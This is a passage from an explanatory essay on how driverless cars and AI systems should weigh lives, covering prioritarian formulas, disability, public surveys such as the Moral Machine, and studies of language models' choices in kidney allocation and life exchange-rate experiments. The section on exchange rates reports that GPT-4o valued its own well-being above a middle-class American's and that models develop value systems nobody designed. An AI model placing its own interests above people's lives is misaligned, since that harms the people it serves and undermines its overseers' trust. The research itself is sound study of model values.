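| Ex post prioritarian, γ = 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ex post prioritarian, γ = 2 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The utilitarian row favours rich people because they live longer and because the model assumes that a year on a higher income contains more well-being. Raising γ removes and then reverses this advantage, but it also makes age matter much more. At γ = 2, a risk to a poor 20-year-old counts about twelve times as much as the same risk to a poor 60-year-old.

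Such differences would greatly affect public spending. Adler considers policies that lower the population's average risk of death this year by 1 in 100,000, with everyone paying the same amount. If only 20-year-olds' risk falls, a utilitarian would accept a cost of up to $72 per person and a prioritarian with γ = 2 would accept up to $223. If only 60-year-olds' risk falls, those limits drop to $27 and $20. The prioritarian would spend eleven times as much on the young group for the same expected number of lives saved.

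Governments more often use the *value per statistical life*, which reflects how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. In the 2021 simulation, this measure generally valued safety for someone at the 90th income percentile more than 20 times as highly as for someone at the 10th. Under the utilitarian and prioritarian rules, this ratio was between 0.5 and 3. *Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2021) explains that, in practice, agencies usually apply one value to everyone in a country, and that values differing by income or age have drawn sharp public criticism. No rule in the table above would support a single value, although it treats people equally.

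The simulations are more useful for showing how the rules behave than for judging what a life is worth, because income is the only thing in them that makes one year better than another. They leave out health, friendship and disability, and nobody in them moves from a low income to a high one.

### Poor survival prospects

A person may already be in danger from something else, such as an infection. If that danger is limited to the current year, it does not change the weight that a utilitarian or an ex post prioritarian gives them. Both formulas compare surviving the year with dying now, so the chance of surviving the year does not affect the result. An ex ante prioritarian gives such a person more weight, which fits the "rule of rescue", the idea that people in the greatest danger should come first.

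A person has a weaker claim to be saved now if they face a danger in later years. Suppose two patients are 60 and will die today without treatment. With treatment, Dara would live to 80, and Eli, who has a heart condition, would live to 70. Dara's claim is twice as strong as Eli's for a utilitarian, 1.87 times as strong with logarithmic weights and 1.75 times as strong with γ = 2. A sharper curve narrows the gap, but Dara's claim always remains stronger.

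Adler shows that the problem extends well beyond prioritarianism. Saving Dara leaves one person with 80 years of life and one with 60, while saving Eli leaves one with 70 and one with 60. An impartial rule disregards who has which lifespan, so if it also counts it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses, it must favour saving Dara. This is true even of the version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, because the worst-off person has 60 years either way.

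Past hardship has the opposite effect. If Dara and Eli would gain the same number of equally good years, but Eli had spent a decade in poverty, an ex post prioritarian would save Eli, while a utilitarian would be indifferent. A prioritarian system must therefore distinguish past hardship from future hardship. A hospital record may show a chronic illness that began last year but omit a miserable childhood, so software that relied on such records would include many of the facts that weaken fragile patients' claims and miss many that strengthen them.

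### If a condition lowers well-being

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a lifelong condition multiplies the well-being in every year of a person's life by k, a number between 0 and 1. If she dies at age a, her lifetime well-being is ka, and if she lives to age b, it is kb. A utilitarian values saving her at

kb − ka = k(b − a)

which is less than the b − a for someone without the condition. With logarithmic weights, the value is

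ln(kb) − ln(ka) = (ln k + ln b) − (ln k + ln a) = ln b − ln a

and k disappears. The condition makes each further year less good, but it also makes her worse off over her whole life, so each unit of benefit counts for more. Under a logarithm the two effects cancel exactly. Adler proves this for any permanent proportional gap in well-being, whatever causes it. If γ is below 1, saving the person with lower well-being counts for less, and if γ is above 1, it counts for more.

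The cancellation holds only if the condition is lifelong and does not change life expectancy. The next table uses k = 0.8 and compares three disabled people aged 40 with a non-disabled person of the same age who would live to 80. Saving the non-disabled person counts as 1.

| Rule | Lifelong condition, would live to 80 | Condition began at 40, would live to 80 | Lifelong condition, would live to 70 |
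|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Square root | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Logarithm | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| γ = 2 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 1.07 |

The person whose condition began at 40 has a weaker claim under every rule, for the same reason as Eli. Her past was as good as the non-disabled person's, and only her future is worse. Logarithmic weights are an unreliable way to make disabled people's lives count equally, because they would treat two wheelchair users of the same age differently if one was born with a spinal condition and the other had a recent accident. A programmer who chose logarithmic weights so that the first wheelchair user would count equally would also have to accept the 11-to-1 ratio between the 20-year-old and the 75-year-old, because the same formula sets both.

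### Whether disability does lower well-being

All these calculations assume that disability lowers quality of life, which many disabled people dispute. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed described their quality of life as good or excellent. They called this the disability paradox, because outsiders tend to assume that such lives go badly. One likely explanation is that outsiders imagine the shock of losing an ability, whereas someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years has had time to adapt.

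The evidence is mixed. The psychologist Richard Lucas used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain for years, and found that those who developed a long-term disability became less satisfied with their lives on average and recovered only slightly. Because these surveys compare the same people before and after, they show what happens after people become disabled better than interviews do. But they provide little evidence about people who have been disabled from birth, and the average drop could come partly from lost work, inaccessible buildings or other people's attitudes. Life satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of well-being, because people may report a good life after learning to expect less from it, whether or not they are disabled.

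The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is a "mere difference" that does not by itself make a person worse off. On her view, it can make some things harder, as many other features of a life do, but much of the disadvantage comes from how society treats disabled people. Critics object that if this were true, it would be harmless to disable somebody. But taking away an ability that someone relies on disrupts their life, even if a person who never had it is just as well off. Barnes's view is less convincing for conditions that involve constant pain or exhaustion. "Disability" covers deafness, paralysis, Down's syndrome and much else, so no single value of k could be right for every disability.

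Even if a condition does lower well-being, a system isn't necessarily right to use that fact when choosing whom to save. Harris calls doing so double jeopardy, since the person first has the disability and then gets a lower priority for rescue because of it. If the loss of well-being comes from poverty or exclusion, the system would also be adding to an injustice. Most people would reject software that preferred rich patients because a year of a rich person's life contains more well-being. In Adler's utilitarian figures, a rich 60-year-old counts twice as much as a poor one, partly for that reason. Anyone who thinks income should make no difference has a similar reason to leave out quality of life with a disability. Adler, Hammitt and Treich note that the Affordable Care Act, the American health law of 2010, prohibits measures that count a life for less because the person is disabled.

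A utilitarian can answer that ignoring quality of life sometimes means doing less good, for instance by treating a patient who will never regain consciousness exactly like one who will recover fully. That is a fair point about extreme cases, but a hospital could deal with them by asking whether treatment would benefit the patient at all, without ranking everyone else's quality of life.

Disabled people can also have strong claims to help without being worse off overall. A car should give a wheelchair user more time to cross because she needs it to cross safely, whether or not her life is going well. Section 5c of the German triage law let doctors consider a patient's chance of survival, which is also separate from how well off the patient is. A diagnosis may help doctors estimate that chance, but it is poor evidence of how much the patient's life is worth living.

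## What people judge when a machine must choose

When a survey makes people choose whether a driverless car should spare a young person or an old one, most favor the young, as do prioritarians who compare whole lives. If the survey also lets them treat both equally, most choose that. People agree much more consistently that a machine should save more lives rather than fewer. They only weakly support extra protection for cyclists and pedestrians.

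### The Moral Machine

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Each visitor saw a driverless car that could not avoid an accident and decided whether it should stay on course, killing one group of one to five characters, or swerve, killing another group instead. Visitors could not choose to toss a coin or treat the groups alike.

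Each session had thirteen dilemmas. Twelve of them tested six contrasts, two dilemmas for each: people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or overweight people, and high or low social status. The website also randomly varied three other factors, making nine in all: whether one group was inside the car, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course.

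To measure a preference, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared characters with a given trait than characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else that varied. For age this is

strength of preference = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. Since one group always dies, visitors must have spared the young in about 74.5% of these choices and the old in about 25.5%. Only the preferences for people over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger. In most countries, the preference for more lives was between roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

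The figure of 0.49 measures how often people favour the young, not how strongly. If every visitor thought that a young life mattered 1% more than an old one, they would all spare the young every time, and the figure would be 1. A programmer therefore cannot conclude from 0.49 that people value an old life at a third of a young one.

Awad and colleagues also compared characters one at a time with an ordinary adult. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than the adult. The four characters they spared most were a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. An old man and an old woman ranked below a homeless person and just above a dog. The only human character ranked lower was a criminal.

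Children may have come first because they are dependent or because they have lived so few years. Fragility cannot be the reason, since old people are also fragile and came near the bottom, and visitors preferred fit people to overweight ones. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak, and it was the only one of the nine preferences whose direction or rank changed when Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's population. The survey could not test whether people want to protect those who lack physical protection, because everyone in the path of the car was certain to die.

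The researchers then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their preferences. A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one includes Latin America and France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. It also tended to be weaker in collectivist cultures, which emphasise respect for older people. But these are differences of degree, as visitors from most countries spared the young in about 70% to 80% of cases, equivalent to a score of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for age.

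The visitors chose to take part, and most of those who gave their details were male, university-educated and in their twenties or thirties. That could have exaggerated the preference for the young but cannot fully explain it, because older visitors favoured the young too.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a wish for equality, because every answer meant killing one group to save the other. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about general policy. About half had to choose, for example, between a car that kills elderly people to save children and one that does the reverse. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

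About 80% of this second group chose equal treatment for children and the elderly. Of the people who had to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those with the third option wanted the car to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of victims. In another study, 993 Americans picked which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9% preferred the one that ignored personal traits and considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die.

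In a reply published with the comment, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. They suggested that fewer people would choose equality if the third option were worded as the car killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, describing a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal traits. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 88.8% wanted it to ignore fitness.

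The reply also presented new data from sliders that some Moral Machine visitors could set after their thirteen dilemmas. There was one slider for each preference, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for gender and fitness was equality, but the answers on age still leaned clearly towards the young. People's slider settings also favoured equality on social status, although their choices in the dilemmas had favoured high-status characters.

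The sliders are weaker evidence on age than the large sample suggests. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, so it started on the children's side for anyone who had spared children. Bigman and Gray's question is also closer to what a programmer has to decide, which is a policy for all cars. Someone can consistently want cars to ignore age and still pick the child when a survey doesn't offer equal treatment as an answer. But "treat equally" doesn't specify what the car should do, and some people who chose it might have disliked a coin toss between a child and an adult.

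### Small chances instead of certain deaths

Julian De Freitas and colleagues reject the whole method in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), arguing that such cases are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. They argue that forced choices are rare and, as Ludden explains in *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, that drivers react too fast to deliberate when something goes wrong. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people seem to have taken a similar view. They wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best result.

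One can test part of the objection by replacing certain death with a risk of death. Krügel and Matthias Uhl did this in three online studies of 1,011 Americans. They started with a trolley heading for five people, and participants could divert it towards one person. They then gave the five a growing chance to escape. In the last version, an empty driverless car had to pass close to either five road workers or one. The table assumes that an accident kills everyone involved.

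| Case | Risk to each of the five | Risk to the single person | Expected deaths (five, one) | Share who would endanger the single person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 100% | 100% | 5, 1 | 92% |
| Trolley | 99% | 100% | 4.95, 1 | 91% |
| Trolley | 20% | 100% | 1, 1 | 49% |
| Driverless car | 1% | 1% | 0.05, 0.01 | 90% |

People gave almost the same answers whether death was certain or had a 1% chance. So the certainty in trolley cases does not seem to distort judgments about numbers much, though this does not address the objection that cars rarely face two bad options.

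The third row is the most informative about vulnerability. Both options have one expected death, so someone who only minimises deaths would have no preference. But the single person was five times as likely to die as each of the others. Anyone who gave even slight priority to the worst-placed person would have left the trolley on course, but about half of the participants diverted it. Some may have thought five deaths at once more than five times as bad as one, and others may have compared the number of people at risk without working out the odds. Either way, few people can have held a firm rule of protecting whoever is in most danger.

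### How much room people give a cyclist

To study ordinary traffic, Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a driverless car between two other road users. Participants could slide the car sideways in 99 steps, and red bars showed how likely a collision was on each side. The overall chance of a collision was very small, but it rose faster and faster as the car moved from the middle towards either edge. Each participant judged one of 29 situations, which varied in how many people sat in the neighbouring cars, whether the road user on the right was a cyclist or a car, and whether participants were asked to imagine themselves inside the driverless car.

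On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants, although this made a collision more likely overall. The study's regression implies that going from one person on each side to five against one led people to shift an empty car by roughly nine of the 99 steps. When they imagined riding in the car, they shifted it by about eight steps, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly identified the middle as the safest position for themselves, so most participants probably knew they were accepting extra risk for the sake of others.

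Other studies have found people to be more selfish. Krügel's thesis describes six earlier surveys in which Jean-François Bonnefon and two colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but would rather buy a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked people to judge as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. They found self-protective tendencies even when one option clearly saved more lives, though people became more willing to save the greater number as more lives were at stake.

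Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they have some chance of surviving, just as someone might enter a burning building to save a child if there is a chance of getting out. A simpler explanation is that participants could be altruistic in this task while adding very little to the passenger's own risk. Near the middle, a small shift of the car raises the chance of a collision on one side by only slightly more than it lowers it on the other. Participants also faced no real risk themselves.

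Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant in the same place. The difference was not statistically significant when the car on the other side held one person (p = 0.088), but it was when that car held four or five. Since every collision killed everyone involved, cyclists' lack of protection cannot explain the difference. Krügel and Uhl say that one could justify the extra room because cyclists impose less risk on others. This is also the responsibility argument for counting a point of risk to the cyclist w times as much as a point to the passenger. The result fits a value of w a little above 1, but it does not show whether people would accept the 1.2 that option B requires. On a real road, a collision is far more likely to kill a cyclist than someone in a car, so even a car that gave cyclists no extra weight would leave them more room than these participants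 did.

The sample was meant to represent the German public, but of the 4,104 people who started the survey, the researchers excluded the 2,297 who did not answer both control questions correctly. Those who remained may have been better than most at reasoning about probabilities.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 people. Some participants first considered what they would want for themselves if they had an equal chance of being each person involved in a dilemma, then judged the ordinary version of it. They made more utilitarian choices than participants who skipped the first step. The experiments covered a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one, a real donation to charity and a policy decision about driverless cars, and the effect appeared in all four.

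Despite the name, this is Harsanyi's equal-chance chooser, not Rawls's, who doesn't know the odds. With an equal chance of being anyone involved, the chooser is more likely to survive if the car spares the larger group. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics. That claims too much, because the experiments gave participants the equal odds, which critics of Harsanyi dispute. The studies do show that many people accept the utilitarian conclusion once they have accepted that premise.

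The same exercise increased support for saving younger patients in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, to imagine not knowing whether they were younger or older and to say who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants, who otherwise opposed saving the younger patient, came to support it. Self-interest can explain the shift without any priority for the worse off. Someone equally likely to be a 20-year-old with 60 years left or a 75-year-old with 10 can expect 30 more years if the hospital saves the younger patient and 5 if it saves the older one.

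Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a result that looks like the opposite. People who chose behind the veil were more likely to put the least advantaged first and to reason in terms of fairness, according to *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"* (Dolan, 2023). The 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that helped a group gather wood. Some players had dense fields of trees and others had sparse ones. The assistant could either raise the group's total by working mainly in the dense fields or help the players with sparse fields.

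In a crash dilemma, each person either lives or dies, and usually nobody is worse off than the others beforehand. In the wood game, the players start from unequal positions and can gain more or less. Suppose the assistant can raise a rich player's harvest from 100 to 110 or a poor player's from 16 to 22. Helping the rich player adds more wood, but if the value of a harvest is the square root of its size, the rich player's gain is worth 0.49 and the poor player's 0.69. Someone with an equal chance of being either player would therefore help the poor one. So a person could use the same rule to save the greater number in a crash and help the worst-off in the game.

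Weidinger and colleagues doubted that this kind of caution was the main reason, because participants' attitudes to risk did not adequately explain their choices. If fairness was the reason, the game is stronger evidence that people value helping the worst-off for its own sake. Even then, it shows only that people will give up some wood to help them, which is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting extra deaths.

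### Whether public preferences should bind a machine

Krügel argues that citizens should have a say in how cars distribute risk because they take part in traffic. He and Uhl suggest that software trained on the judgments of a representative sample could help build a consensus. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out* adds the practical point that people can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they dislike, in which case even the best rules do no good.

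In the earlier example of a region with 130 road deaths a year, driverless cars would cut the deaths to 85 under one policy and to 87 under another. If the first policy put off half of all drivers, and deaths fell in proportion to the number of driverless cars, about 108 people would die, so the second policy would be much better. But choosing policies by how many drivers accept them gives the most power to people who buy cars. A cyclist who dislikes how driverless cars behave still has to share the road with them, and the buyers in Bonnefon's surveys wanted protection for themselves.

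People may also reject their own choices when they see them as a policy, as Moral Machine visitors did with social status. Krügel reports that philosophers also object that surveys collect preferences without the reasons for them, that some preferences may be racist, and that people's views may change once they have experience of driverless cars. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) argues that it is a deeper mistake to work out what one driver should do and then make that the rule for every car. A driver who swerves away from a child makes a single decision in a panic. If every car were programmed to spare the younger person, old people would know each time they crossed a road that a car forced to choose would hit them instead of someone younger.

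Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, similarly distinguish an individual's question about how to treat other people's interests from a community's question about what its members should do together about their shared ends. They think rules for automated cars belong to the second question. This supports deciding the rules democratically, but not by survey. In a public debate, older people could argue against a rule and propose another, whereas the Moral Machine only added up the choices of people who were mostly much younger.

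The strongest reason against treating survey results as binding is that doing so would shift deaths onto old people. If cars chose at random in a thousand unavoidable crashes where each had to kill either an old person or a young one, about 500 of each would die. If they followed the majority, they would kill the old person every time, because a rule based on a 75% majority doesn't spare the old in the remaining 25% of cases. The total number of deaths would be the same, but all the dead would be from the group already more likely to die in an ordinary collision. Supporters can appeal to the fair innings argument, but today's old people never benefited from such a policy, and the support of older participants in the ventilator study depended on imagining that they might be young.

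Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must follow their results. They warn that the public will react angrily when a driverless car kills a child, and that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why. It could answer that a ban on ranking people by age also protects everyone who will grow old, and that most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age. Public preferences seem a better guide to questions that such a ban leaves open, such as how much extra risk passengers should accept to give cyclists more room. Researchers would need to ask both habitual cyclists and people who cannot avoid travelling by car, and show them the expected deaths on each side. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach, favoured by some scholars, that combines laypeople's intuitions with expert judgment.

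Engineers who ignore surveys may still build the public's habits into their cars. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* notes that training for end-to-end driving software centres on copying behaviour. If the drivers it copies pass too close to cyclists, the car may learn to do the same, even if those drivers would give cyclists more room when answering a survey about where to position the car.

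## How language models' choices compare with people's

When a language model has to choose which of two people to save, it usually picks the one most people would pick, such as the younger patient or pedestrian. It differs from people mainly in hard cases, where people disagree with one another, weigh several traits together and sometimes want to toss a coin. A model tends to give the same answer each time, often because of a single trait.

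Most of these experiments use general-purpose chatbots rather than planners like Munich's, which follow written cost functions. An engineer cannot look up the value of a life in a chatbot's code, so researchers have to infer it from its answers. Most of the models they tested came out between 2024 and the first half of 2026, and newer ones may answer differently.

### How researchers infer what a life is worth

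Studies of language models' preferences usually start with a forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. A single answer shows which option the model picks under that wording, but not how strong the preference is or whether there is one, since a model with no preference still has to pick a letter. Researchers ask each question in both orders because many models favour an option for its position in the list.

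Researchers can calculate a model's preference weight from many forced choices, as the Moral Machine did for people. For age, the weight measures how often the model favours the young, not how much more a young life counts. The same is true of the human figure of 0.49.

Exchange rates are an attempt to measure that amount. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

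P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives about 84%. The researchers find the averages that best fit the model's answers. For each group of people, they then fit a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two groups have the same a, one life in the second group is worth as much as exp((b₂ − b₁)/a) lives in the first. The exchange rate therefore depends on a, which measures how strongly the model responds to numbers. If the two values of b differ by 1.15, the rate is about 3 to 1 when a is 1 and about 10 to 1 when a is 0.5. If saving a hundred lives hardly counted for more than saving one, a slight preference for one country would produce a huge exchange rate. The curve also gives the same value to going from 100 lives saved to 200 as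 to going from one to two, which anyone who wanted to minimise deaths would have to reject.

Researchers can also ask a model to explain its choice, then count the values that appear in the explanation. But a model can write a fluent justification for either option, so the stated reasons may not be what produced the choice.

### Larger models and the Moral Machine

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, January 2026) reports how 75 model configurations answered written versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. They included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude, and some models were tested both with and without extended reasoning. The models had between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Standard models judged 10,000 dilemmas each, and the slower reasoning models judged 5,000 each.

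Takemoto calculated each model's nine preference weights, m₁ to m₉, and compared them with the weights for the website's human visitors, h₁ to h₉:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A distance D of zero would mean that the model had the same average preferences as the visitors. Larger models came closer, following a power law in which D is proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large has a D about 21% smaller. The fitted line puts a typical model with a billion parameters at about 1.4 and one with a trillion, a thousand times as large, at about half that, 0.7.

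Size explains only half of the variation in models' distance from people's choices, so many models don't fit the trend line closely. The smallest models vary the most. Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, mainly the small ones. According to Takemoto's equation, it cuts the distance by about 30% at a billion parameters and 9% at a hundred billion, and the benefit disappears at roughly 550 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but nearly all of them came out in 2024 or 2025, which is little time for a trend to appear. Takemoto also had to use published estimates for the sizes of proprietary models.

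Takemoto describes a shorter distance as better alignment with human preferences, but it may not be better for a vulnerable person. If a model matched the visitors on the eight factors other than age, its distance would be 0.49 if it ignored age, which is the full size of the human preference for the young, and 0.51 if it spared the young every time. The measure therefore hardly distinguishes a machine that obeys the German and EU bans on weighing age from one that always sacrifices the old. A perfect score would also require a model to favour people of high social status, as visitors did in the dilemmas but not on the sliders.

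According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that discusses 2024 work by Takemoto, the larger models roughly shared people's average preferences but applied them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic way. For example, visitors spared the old about a quarter of the time, while such a model would hardly ever do so.

### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, reports that they presented the work in June at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability. The models, from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared the models' answers with those that people with no specified medical training had given to the same questions in earlier studies.

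Fourteen questions asked which of two patients should get a kidney, describing them by age (18, 32, 55 or 90), daily drinks before diagnosis (none, one or two) and number of dependants (none, one or two). In nine of the questions, the patients differed in only one trait. Each model answered the whole set 60 times. Like most people, the models chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed about dependants, who could include young children. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models matched most people in choosing the patient with more, but stopped matching them when age or drinking also differed. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers, depending on the model.

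Dickerson and colleagues tested how models combine traits using eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A group of 289 people had already judged all 28 possible pairs, and each model judged every pair 30 times. People and models agreed on the two best and two worst profiles. For the four profiles in between, people usually gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the opposite.

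People also made exceptions. They might give the kidney to the 70-year-old if the 30-year-old drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old, whatever the patients' health or drinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose a patient who rarely drank over one who drank heavily. Other differences affected these models' choices only when the patients were the same on the first factor. Because the experiment used only two ages, it can't show whether a model that gave great weight to a forty-year gap would make exceptions for a gap of five years.

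When one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people usually agreed on the choice, and the models chose the same way. A further set of questions used trade-offs on which people are known to disagree, and there most models often preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. These priorities disadvantage patients who are old, have other illnesses, or are too disabled to work. None of these traits measures poverty directly, but a patient who is out of work may well be poor.

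### Tossing a coin

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the fourteen questions with an extra answer, "flip a coin". People used it fairly evenly across the questions, but the models hardly used it. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people. They also tried other undecided answers, such as that both patients deserve the kidney, that the patients are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The wording affected the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but models still rarely declined to choose.

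Hosseini suggests in Fetzer's article that people may toss a coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome, so indecision isn't always a sign of careful thought. A hospital also needs an answer, and tossing a coin between patients with very different chances of survival would lead to more deaths. But a definite answer is harder to defend when it depends on which company's model the hospital bought. DeepSeek and Llama can choose differently between a sober 70-year-old and a heavy-drinking 30-year-old, and a doctor couldn't tell from either model's answer that the case was close.

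Dickerson and colleagues tried to correct this by training four smaller models on people's decisions. They had 40 decisions from each of 132 people, and used each person's first 30 for training and the other ten for testing. The table shows how often the models predicted a person's choice correctly.

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin toss, before | With a coin toss, after |
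|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

A decision tree, a much simpler program that the researchers fitted to the same data, scored 78% and 64%. Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because people who see the same two patients choose differently and the model has information only about the patients. But although training taught the models to choose a coin toss, they usually did so in different cases from people. More than 60% of their undecided answers came where the person had made a choice, and they chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

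### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues reported in February 2025 that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single scale of utility more closely. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of the sampled cases for the largest models. They concluded that models develop value systems that nobody designed.

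*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, an October 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, repeated the method on newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that came close to valuing people equally across race and sex. The post also quotes GPT-4o's original order of nationalities, with Nigerians first, then Pakistanis and Indians, and Americans last. That order runs roughly from poorer countries to richer ones, but it isn't clear evidence of the extra weight that prioritarians give the worse off, because the questions mentioned nationality and not income, and a poor American would have come last too.

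There are two good reasons to doubt that these numbers describe what GPT-4o would do with actual lives. First, the model was asked which state of the world it prefers, without being told that anybody dies under the other option, so it could have been choosing the more welcome piece of news. Second, and more important, it could not answer that it had no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same countries with two rating scales. The model again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that answer.

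This removes most of the case that GPT-4o places little value on American lives, but it doesn't show that the preference is harmless. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and a dispatcher with one ambulance and two patients can't choose a midpoint between them. The safest reading is that the model had a weak preference that appears when nothing else decides the choice. Designers could remove its effect by having the system choose at random in such cases.

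The exchange rates also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues gave five models the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. They collected 122,500 answers from each model, covering 50 outcomes. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, so a rate of 10 to 1 in one task could be about 4 to 1 in another.

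The models' broad ranking held in every context, with large disasters far below small gains. Rankings within a category changed much more, and those of human lives in different regions were among the least stable, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its regional rankings nearly intact. Its comparisons of deaths with other outcomes were less stable. For six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when the question was part of the school essay, but it never did so when the question was asked without a task.

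The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, from June 2026, applies a similar method to later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It measures which people, companies or countries a model trusts or prefers to see gain influence. It does not update the exchange rates between lives, because a model could trust one government more than another without valuing its citizens' lives more.

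### Repeating an answer and being consistent

In the kidney study, the models were more predictable than people, but a model can give the same answer to the same question sixty times and still contradict itself when the question changes slightly. Wasson, Song and colleagues tested this directly in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, published in November 2026. Between January and April, they asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven values, such as physical care, fairness, loyalty or authority.

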